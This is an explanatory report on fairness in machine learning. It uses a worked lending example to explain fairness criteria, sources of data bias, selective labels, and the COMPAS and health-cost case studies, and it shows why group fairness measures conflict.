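# Understanding, mitigating and accounting for bias: three families of fair machine learning methods and their limits

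## The three families and the terms they share

Fair machine learning is the study of how models that learn from data about people may come to treat some groups worse than others, and how to measure and reduce this. It mostly concerns important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a university place. Researchers on educational and employment tests worked out several of today's fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists later rediscovered them, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023).

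A common way to sort fair machine learning methods into three families comes from the survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) by Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues. Work on understanding bias studies how it gets into data and how fairness could be defined mathematically. Work on mitigating bias changes the data, the training or the outputs. Work on accounting for bias documents and explains what a system does. The three families share a small set of terms, most of which come from the task of predicting something about a person and then acting on the prediction.

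### From records to a decision

A lender wants to know whether a loan applicant will repay. It has records of earlier borrowers that show their income, debts, length of credit history, and whether they repaid. The facts available at the time of application are the *features*, and the recorded outcome, repaid or not, is the *label*. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns that link features to labels and produces a *model*, a rule that turns a new applicant's features into a prediction.

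The prediction is usually a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves applicants who score above a chosen threshold. The right threshold depends on what defaults cost and what repaid loans earn. If a default costs *c* times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even when the probability of repayment is *c*/(1 + *c*). That is 75% at a ratio of three to one and about 86% at six to one, the ratio Barocas and colleagues use for illustration. With the same model, an applicant who scores 80% gets the loan in the first case but not in the second.

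The decision can also change the world that the model describes. The textbook's *Introduction* describes machine learning as a loop in which people record measurements of the world as data, an algorithm turns the data into a model, someone acts on the model's predictions, and those actions change the patterns in the next round of data. For example, a published forecast that a house will sell cheaply may put off buyers and so lower the price.

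Labels deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because someone has to choose how to define them. In the Federal Reserve credit data that the textbook analyses, a person counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on any one account, or after acquiring a new collection account or an adverse public record. Someone who repaid one loan on time but fell 90 days behind on another therefore counts as a bad risk, even when the label is used to judge the first loan. Lenders created the notion of creditworthiness for their own purposes, and the recorded label may differ from the outcome people care about.

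A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. United States law protects race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, among others. The attribute may or may not be among the features. Removing it often achieves little, because other features can act as *proxies* that carry the same information. An investigation can also miss unequal treatment if it examines too few attributes. A lender that compares only men with women will not notice that it refuses older women far more often than younger ones.

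### Bias and disparity

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers switch between them. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction, like a delivery forecast that is always a few hours too early. Machine learning researchers also speak of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that let a model generalise, such as a preference for simple rules. Ntoutsi and colleagues use "bias" to mean a decision's inclination for or against a person or group, "especially in a way considered to be unfair". Barocas and colleagues mostly avoid the word in this social sense because different disciplines understand it differently. Below, *bias* means a systematic skew in data, in a model or in its use that leads to unfair decisions, and *statistical bias* refers to the statistical sense.

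A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups, which may or may not be unfair. The textbook's example is Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities, White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live at an address that qualified. The size of a disparity is not enough to establish discrimination, which also depends on whether the disparity is justified and whether it does harm. Amazon defended its system on grounds of cost and efficiency, and said that race was not an explicit factor. The case for harm rests on the history of segregation in those cities. Barocas and colleagues remark that nobody would have protested in the same way if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

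### Where the three families come from

The 2020 survey had 23 authors, including computer scientists, lawyers and two researchers from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Their understanding family covered three subjects. The first was the social and institutional origins of bias, including ordinary procedures that unintentionally favour some groups. The second was how bias shows up in data, through sensitive attributes and their proxies or through groups that appear too rarely or too often. The third was how to define fairness, for which they counted more than 20 definitions in computer science alone.

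Mitigation methods fall into three families according to the stage at which they intervene. *Pre-processing* alters the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight than others or by changing the labels of cases near the line between approval and refusal. *In-processing* alters the training procedure, typically by adding a penalty or constraint that reduces disparity at the expense of some accuracy. *Post-processing* adjusts the finished model or its outputs, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

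Accounting for bias began as an odd mixture of three kinds of work. The first was bias-aware data collection, done before any model existed. It included checklists and structured questioning of experts about how skewed a body of evidence is, and careful design of the tasks given to crowd workers who label data. The second was formal description with *ontologies*, machine-readable vocabularies that define the things in a domain and the relations between them. Lung cancer, for example, differs between men and women in its causes, risk factors and biology. A data set with unequal numbers of men and women may therefore be accurate, and a formal note of the reasons would keep a later user from "correcting" it. The third was explanation, which included simple models that imitate a complicated one, models simple enough to read directly, and methods that explain one decision at a time.

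The scheme also served as a research plan for NoBIAS, the EU-funded project whose grant supported the survey. Wolfgang Nejdl of Leibniz University Hannover, who co-wrote the survey, coordinated the project, which ran from January 2020 to June 2024 and trained 15 doctoral researchers. CORDIS, the European Commission's record of the research it funds, lists the project's aims as understanding the challenges of bias, countering bias with new algorithms, explaining results automatically and documenting the whole process.

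The families acquired a second meaning in the project's own reports. The survey had sorted methods by the researcher's aim, but CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers 2020 and 2021, ties each family to a stage of the process: understanding to data, mitigating to algorithms, and accounting to results. The two classifications do not match. Bias-aware data collection is accounting in the survey, though it happens long before there are results, and reweighting the training data is mitigation in both schemes, though it does not change the algorithm. "Accounting" may therefore have different meanings in two papers from this tradition.

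Linking accounting to results usefully led the project to add monitoring over time to its list, alongside explanation and accountability. The project's researchers argued that a system can produce biased results even after someone has corrected its data and modified its algorithm. Turning a continuous score into a yes or no can introduce new bias, and so can *concept drift*, a change over time in the relation between features and outcomes. A model that passed every check at launch may therefore fail a year later. By 2024, when NoBIAS published its policy paper, monitoring and explanation were the two main technical parts of accounting. The paper's overview of policy also had a separate heading for *audits*, structured tests of a system against a stated standard. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the 15, includes the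 policy paper as a chapter.

Ferrara's thesis also shows how far the families overlap. One chapter uses explanations, a tool of accounting, to detect unequal treatment, which is a task of understanding. If one feature counts in a group's favour and another counts against it, the two effects can cancel and leave approval rates equal, so comparing outcomes would not reveal the unequal treatment. The method instead computes how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If the second model predicts better than chance, the model that made the decisions treats the groups differently.

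This kind of overlap is common. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) classified 95 studies by purpose and found that 75 set out to find bias, 56 to mitigate it and 21 to explain why it occurs. These categories match the three families only roughly, but the counts add up to 152, so many of the studies had more than one purpose. Research into causes is by far the smallest group, which raises the question of how well the field explains where unfairness comes from. Ntoutsi and colleagues cautioned at the outset that it is naive to expect technical solutions to suffice for a problem whose roots are not only technical.

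### One lender, a thousand loans

To illustrate the measures, suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. All of them received loans, so the lender knows who repaid. It runs a model on these records to see whom the model would have approved.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid | 360 | 160 |
| Defaulted | 240 | 240 |
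| Approved by the model | 360 | 160 |
| Approved, and repaid | 288 | 128 |
| Approved, but defaulted | 72 | 32 |
| Refused, but had repaid | 72 | 32 |
| Refused, and had defaulted | 168 | 208 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive. It is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. A positive outcome is repayment, and a positive decision is an approval. Many real credit models predict default instead, which swaps the meaning of every error rate below. Barocas and colleagues warn that this regularly causes confusion.

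The model is more accurate for group B, where it gets 336 of 400 people right (84%), than for group A, where it gets 456 of 600 right (76%). But accuracy combines two mistakes that affect the people concerned very differently, refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who will default, while fairness measures count them separately.

### Three ways to compare the groups

The textbook reduces dozens of published criteria to three basic ones, and each measure below is a form of one of them. In the formulas, Y is the label, Ŷ is the model's decision, and G is the group. A value of 1 means a positive outcome for Y and a positive decision for Ŷ.

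**Demographic parity** asks for equal rates of positive decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The model approves 360 of 600 people in group A, or 60%, and 160 of 400 in group B, or 40%, so demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points. In practice, people often tolerate some gap, setting either a maximum difference or a minimum ratio between the rates. The ratio here is 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Some writers connect a minimum of 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" from US discussions of disparate impact, the legal term for neutral rules that burden one group more heavily. Demographic parity does not use the label, which is an advantage if the label is untrustworthy, but it also means a lender could satisfy the measure by choosing carefully in one group and approving people at random in the other.

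**Equalized odds** brings the label in. The thought behind it is that people who repaid had a stronger claim to approval than people who defaulted, so the comparison should run among repayers and, separately, among defaulters. For each value of y, 0 and 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

With y = 1, the formula compares *true positive rates*, the share of repayers whom the model approves. The rate is 80% in both groups (288 of 360 in group A and 128 of 160 in group B). With y = 0, it compares *false positive rates*, the share of defaulters whom the model approves. This rate is 30% in group A (72 of 240) and 13.3% in group B (32 of 240), so a defaulter is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A. The model therefore fails equalized odds, which requires both rates to match across groups. It does satisfy a weaker version called *equality of opportunity*, which requires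 only that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group.

**Predictive parity** holds if, among the people the model approves, the same share repays in each group.

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

In group A, 288 of the 360 approved borrowers repaid, and in group B, 128 of 160 did. Both shares are 80%, so predictive parity holds, and the lender faces the same risk of default when it approves a borrower from either group.

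That 80% equals the true positive rate only because the model in this example approves exactly as many people in each group as repaid, which gives the two fractions the same denominator. In general they differ, and papers do not always distinguish them carefully. Ntoutsi and colleagues describe calibration as equality of "true positive probabilities" across groups. Calibration is actually a relative of predictive parity that applies to scores. It is calculated among people with the same score, whereas the true positive rate is calculated among people who repaid. In each group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% should repay.

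Predictive parity is also weaker than the criterion it comes from, which Barocas and colleagues call *sufficiency*. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires the groups to have equal repayment rates among the people refused as well as among those approved. Of the 240 people the model refuses in group A, 168 had defaulted (70%), compared with 208 of the 240 it refuses in group B (86.7%). Refusals are therefore wrong 30% of the time in group A and 13.3% of the time in group B, a difference that predictive parity does not measure. The lender could not fix everything by moving its thresholds, because with base rates of 60% and 40%, a model that approves some repayers and some defaulters cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

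## How bias enters data: samples, labels and proxies

The lender's base rates of 60% and 40% come from its own records, so any errors in those records affect every comparison between the groups. Different faults can look the same in a table but need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives two examples. In the first, a medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that her data include too few women who had heart attacks, adds more, and the model improves. In the second, her colleague's model rates job applicants from their CVs and gives women lower ratings than men. He also collects more data on women, but this changes nothing. His labels are scores from human assessors, so if the assessors scored women too low, the new data contain the same error.

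Their framework follows a system from data collection to use and names seven sources of harm along the way. Applied to the lender, they might look like this:

| Source | Where it arises | What could happen at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world that the data describe | Employers long paid group B less, and the records show those incomes correctly |
| Representation bias | Sampling | The records include few recent immigrants |
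| Measurement bias | Choosing and recording features and labels | One branch reports late payments more strictly than another |
| Aggregation bias | Modelling | One model reads irregular income the same way for office staff and seasonal workers |
| Learning bias | Training | A smaller, cheaper model loses the patterns of unusual borrowers |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | All the test records come from one city |
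| Deployment bias | Use | Staff use a repayment score to set interest rates |

Aggregation, learning and deployment bias can arise even from flawless data. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which compressing a model widened the gap in accuracy between common and rare kinds of examples, because a model with little capacity keeps the most frequent patterns. The other four sources of bias concern the data used for training or testing.

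### Who is in the sample

A model can learn little about a group that has few records in its training data. A group may have few records because developers collected the data in one place and use the system in another, for example Boston and then Indianapolis. The method of collection may also reach some people more easily than others, as when medical data cover only patients who seemed ill enough for further tests. Some groups are small even in a perfect sample. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a model for that age range will probably be less reliable for them.

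Researchers have widely used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, to train image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on it did significantly worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan or India.

A developer can detect the problem by comparing the make-up of the sample with that of the people the system will serve, and then calculating error rates for each group. These rates are hard to estimate for small groups. If the lender sets aside 300 of its 1,000 records for testing and a group makes up 5% of those 300, that group has 15 people, and one extra mistake moves its error rate by almost seven percentage points. If a group's error rate falls when the developer adds data, the sample was at least part of the problem. If the rate doesn't change,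 the labels are worth checking.

Test data can have the same gaps as training data, so testing can miss the resulting errors. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined commercial face analysis products that performed tasks such as guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It broke down the results by skin colour and gender together and found that the products performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women. Suresh and Guttag explain that the usual benchmarks had missed this because dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A. A product that misjudged a third of the dark-skinned women in IJB-A and nobody else would still score 98.5% on that benchmark. Developers later tested other systems on more balanced sets of faces, which encouraged them to build models that work across groups. *Gender Shades* measured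 products from 2018, so its results reveal little about current ones.

### What gets recorded

Most features and labels stand in for something that nobody can record directly, as a credit score does for creditworthiness. Suresh and Guttag call all these stand-ins proxies. In this report, "proxy" still has its narrower meaning of a variable that gives information about a sensitive attribute.

A proxy can fail because it is too simple, as when a college measures students' success by their grades alone. It can also fail because it is measured differently across groups. Doctors miss or misdiagnose some conditions more often in some groups, particularly conditions that cause pain, so a diagnosis means something different in each group. Re-arrest, which the COMPAS risk tool uses as a proxy for reoffending, has a similar weakness where police patrol some communities more heavily than others.

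Errors that differ between groups do the most obvious damage, but purely random error can also do harm. It averages out in a numerical outcome if there are enough data, whereas in a feature it weakens the pattern that a model learns from that feature, however many records there are. If a bank records one group's incomes less carefully, income will predict less well for that group. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), the earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, therefore goes too far in treating purely random error as harmless if there are enough data.

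The best way to check a label or proxy for bias is to measure the same thing a second way. If the relationship between the two measures differs between groups, at least one is skewed.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known demonstration of this check comes from health care. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software predicts who needs one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The data, from 2013 to 2015, covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of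 them insured. Patients in the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The software did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical cost for the year. This was a defensible choice because sicker people cost more on average, insurers already hold the figures, and the programme exists partly to save money. The scores also passed one test of fairness, as they were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close among the highest scores.

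The score was badly calibrated for illness. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients' 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs, and predicting cost more accurately would not help.

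Diagnoses are also measurements, and if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than 26.3%. Laboratory results are less prone to this error, and they showed a gap in the same direction.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same records, changing only the outcome each predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

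| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are plausible and all three models work reasonably well, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and the last. The larger rise reported in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

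Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In a calculation on existing records, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The revised software had not yet reached hospitals when the paper appeared, so the study did not measure how the change affected patients.

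Few investigators have access to a commercial model's inputs, outputs and label all at once. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a less demanding way to check for the same problem, a measure called AEquity that depends on how readily a model learns from each group's records. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. The method can find a better label only if the data already contain one.

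### Labels that exist only for some people

Another problem is that the lender learns whether people repay only if they get a loan. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. The running example avoided this problem by covering only past borrowers, but a model in use must also judge people whom the loan officers would have refused.

Suppose the 1,000 borrowers came from 1,600 applicants, 800 in each group, and the officers turned down 200 people in group A and 400 in group B. Nobody knows how many of those 600 would have repaid. If none would have, the base rate among group B's applicants is 160 of 800, or 20%. If all would have, it is 560 of 800, or 70%. The range for group A is 45% to 70%, so the records are not enough to tell even which group has the higher base rate.

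Fairness measures that use the label have the same problem. Among past borrowers, the model approved 80% of repayers in each group, so it satisfied equality of opportunity. But if the model would also refuse everyone the officers refused, and all those people would have repaid, its true positive rate falls to 51% in group A (288 of 560) and 23% in group B (128 of 560). Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use labels, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out.

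*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests of real credit models on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses a second model to fill in the missing labels. If that model learns only from approved applicants, its guesses are reliable only if refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same features. This assumption fails when loan officers base decisions on relevant information that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also offers a more cautious approach, which gives the full range of results that the missing labels allow, like the ranges above. This needs weaker assumptions, but the range may be too wide to support a conclusion.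 The lender could narrow it by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults.

Without such an experiment, a mistake can persist. If the model wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender stops lending to it and never sees the repayments that would expose the error.

*Feedback loops* of this kind can also create false evidence, especially where a system decides whom to watch. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers under unequal supervision. Suppose workers at each of two factories make 100 errors a month, but inspectors check 20% of the work at the first and 40% at the second, so they record 20 errors and 40. If the manager divides next month's inspections in proportion to recorded errors, the split stays the same, and the second factory continues to look twice as bad. If the manager sends every inspector to the second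 factory, the first will have no recorded errors. Dividing recorded errors by the share of work inspected shows that both factories make 100 errors a month, but this requires a record of how much work was inspected at each.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

Suppose the lender takes the obvious step of deleting the sensitive attribute but keeps each borrower's district. The north has 480 borrowers from group A and 80 from group B, and the south has 120 from group A and 320 from group B.

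The standard test for proxies is to train a model to predict the deleted attribute from the remaining features, then compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common group. Always guessing group A is right 60% of the time. Predicting A in the north and B in the south is right for 800 of 1,000 people, or 80%, so district is a strong proxy.

Suppose that within each group, people repay equally often in both districts. The north then has 320 repayers among 560 borrowers (57%), and the south has 200 among 440 (45%). A simple model that uses only district, and approves anyone more likely than not to repay, lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B without using group as an input. District helps to predict repayment here only because it is correlated with group membership.

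The test should use all the features together, because several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. It should also run on records that the model did not train on. If the smaller group is only 5% of the data, guessing the larger group every time is 95% accurate, so the tester should check the success rate within each group.

A positive result shows that the information is available, but not that the lending model uses it. Ferrara's method examines whether the model uses it by predicting the group from each feature's contribution to the decisions. A positive result also doesn't show that a feature is illegitimate. Income, for example, may predict group membership and also bear directly on whether someone can repay. It is therefore useful to check whether the feature still predicts repayment within each group. In this example district does not, while income probably would.

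Deleting a sensitive attribute can also make unequal treatment harder to find. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases where proxies absorb the attribute's influence, so that a ranking of the model's most important features looks neutral.

Deleting an attribute such as race would not be safe even if the data set contained no proxies for it. The health software excluded race, and its main fault was in the label. In other cases, accurate prediction requires the attribute. Suresh and Guttag note that HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways across ethnic groups and between men and women. A single model that ignores those differences may suit no group well.

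### Tracing a disparity to particular records

The checks so far concern a whole label, a whole feature or a group's share of the sample, but some recent methods look for individual biased records. *AIM* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores each record by comparing the person's outcome with those of similar people in the other group. For example, the record of a woman who was refused a loan gets a high score if similar men got loans.

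The method has three steps:

1. **Similarity.** The user decides how far two people's numbers may differ, and how many of their categories, before they stop being comparable. AIM links comparable people into a network and counts two people as more similar if a random walk from one tends to reach the other.
2. **Credibility.** A record is credible if similar people in the same group have the same label. This keeps a freak approval or a typing error from counting for much.
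3. **Bias score.** Each person in the other group gets a weight, similarity times credibility. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to people with the opposite label.

Suppose the woman is compared with three men. Two got loans, and they have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 and credibilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The third did not get a loan, and he has a similarity of 0.2 and a credibility of 0.3. Multiplying each man's similarity by his credibility gives weights of 0.45, 0.24 and 0.06, so her score is 0.69 / 0.75, or 0.92. The men who contributed most to the score also help explain it, and an expert can inspect their files.

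When Liu and colleagues removed high-scoring records from the COMPAS data and retrained the model, disparities fell. Removing the same number at random had no effect. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because removing records whose labels differ between similar men and women, or between similar people of different races, should reduce disparities whether or not anyone discriminated.

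One of the paper's own cases shows the difficulty. In US census data, a 32-year-old married woman with a bachelor's degree and a professional job scored 0.996 because similar men had high incomes and she did not. But she worked for local government, while the men who contributed most to her score worked for private companies or for themselves. Discrimination may explain the gap, but so may the type of employer. The score is also symmetrical, so it doesn't show whose label is wrong. A man with a high income scored 0.71 because similar women had low incomes.

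Later methods estimate how individual training records affect the model. *IFFair* (2025) uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one record were missing. It adds up the effects on each group and reweights the records based on the totals. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) start from one person's prediction and look for a few training labels that would reverse it if flipped. They rank the labels by their estimated effect on the prediction and by how similarly the network responds to that person and the person in the training record. They then flip the top-ranked labels, retrain the model and check whether the prediction changes.

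On a small German data set, flipping a single label could reverse the prediction for 38 of the 182 people tested, and the method found all 38. On four larger data sets, it reversed between 9% and 22% of predictions by changing at most 0.1% of the labels. A reversal shows that a decision was fragile, but it points to bias only if there was already reason to distrust the changed labels. Kim and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the social sciences.

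### Skewed compared with what?

AIM identified biased records with 97.0% to 99.8% accuracy in one set of tests, all on artificial data. Liu and colleagues created two identical groups and then discriminated against one of them, either by moving its threshold for a positive label or by flipping 10% of its labels, so they knew which records were biased.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) used only simulated data for the same reason in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, a study of programs that flag unusual cases, such as possible fraud. They argued that nobody understands real data sets well enough to know which biases they contain. Their simulation began with two groups of equal size and base rates, then removed records, added noise or disguised group membership. They pointed out that the resulting differences between groups could also occur naturally, and that the programs can treat the groups unequally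 in either case.

Someone therefore has to decide what the data ought to look like, and researchers disagree about the standard. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists more than forty sources of bias but counts only systematic errors as bias. Under this definition, a real, well-studied difference between groups is not bias, though it may be unfair. Suresh and Guttag's category of historical bias, by contrast, covers harm that comes from accurate data. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its image search to show more women among the results for "CEO". That change made the results less accurate by the first standard but may have corrected a bias by the second.

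Obermeyer and colleagues could avoid much of this dispute because they had a second measure, patients' actual health, that almost everyone would accept as closer to the programme's purpose. The lender has no comparable measure. Group B's 40% repayment rate might reflect stricter reporting of its late payments, lower wages, or loan officers who happened to pick riskier borrowers from that group, and the 1,000 records could look the same in all three cases.

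## What group measures detect and where they conflict

The lender's model approves 80% of repayers in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay. But it approves 30% of defaulters in group A and only 13.3% in group B. This gap follows arithmetically from the groups' different base rates of repayment, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

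### Deriving the conflict

Let p be a group's base rate and PPV, the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive decisions that prove right. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In a group of N people, pN repay, and the model approves TPR × pN of them. These people make up a share PPV of everyone approved, so the number of approved defaulters is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N defaulters in the group gives:

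FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

With the lender's figures:

- Group A: (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.30
- Group B: (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.133

Only the formula's first term, the ratio of repayers to defaulters, differs between the groups. It is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times as high. The formula applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, including those a loan officer makes by instinct.

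If the lender keeps both groups' predictive values at 80%, it can only move the gap from false positive rates to true positive rates. To lower group A's false positive rate to 13.3%, it would have to approve only 128 of the group's 360 repayers, refusing 232 people who would have repaid instead of 72. It could not raise group B's false positive rate to 30%, because that would require a true positive rate of 180%. The lender could instead let the predictive values differ. If the model approved 40 more defaulters in group B, both error rates would match and equalized odds would hold, but the model would be less accurate, and only 64% of the people it approved in group B would repay.

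Chouldechova thought that unequal predictive values might sometimes be the best choice, because the alternatives can reduce a disparity among one set of people but increase it among another.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people with a positive outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people with a negative outcome. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

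The lender's figures show why. If its scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then:

- Group A: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6
- Group B: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores zero. If the base rates were equal, even a useless model that gave everyone the same score could meet all three conditions.

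Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. How much this matters in practice depends on how large a difference between groups people will accept. Chouldechova found that letting predictive values differ by a few percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, cite later research suggesting that a model may have small disparities on several measures at once.

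Group measures can also conflict with *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. If the lender sets a lower threshold for group B to equalise approval rates, it may approve someone in group B and refuse someone in group A with the same score. A single threshold avoids this but leaves the approval rates unequal. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that individual fairness depends on someone deciding which people count as similar. If that decision rests on biased features, consistent treatment will preserve the bias.

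### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between measures became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk". A positive decision here is a higher-risk score, which, unlike a loan approval, burdens the person who receives it. A false positive is a defendant who received such a score but had no new arrest.

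| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since roughly 60% of the people with one in each group were arrested again. Both calculations were right, but ProPublica's covered only people with no new arrest and Northpointe's covered only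 people with higher scores.

The formula connects the two results. Black defendants' false positive rate was 1.91 times that of White defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from Black defendants' higher true positive rate, and 0.85 from their slightly higher predictive value. If both groups had had the same predictive value and true positive rate, the difference in base rates would still have made Black defendants' false positive rate 63% higher.

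Chouldechova also checked whether other differences between defendants explained the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. These factors explain part of the gap, and unrecorded differences may explain more.

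ProPublica's data also included too many people with a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had applied a two-year cutoff only to people with no new arrest. Correcting this lowered the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate barely changed, because it is calculated only among people with no new arrest. The predictive value, however, depends on the share of people with a new arrest. If the error rates stay the same, the formula implies that the predictive value for all defendants together falls from 61% to about 52%.

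### Re-arrest is not re-offending

A more basic problem is that neither side knew who had committed another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people with no new arrest may therefore have re-offended. Suppose that half of each group re-offends, but police catch 80% of re-offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%, and researchers will find a conflict between fairness measures that comes only from the difference in policing.

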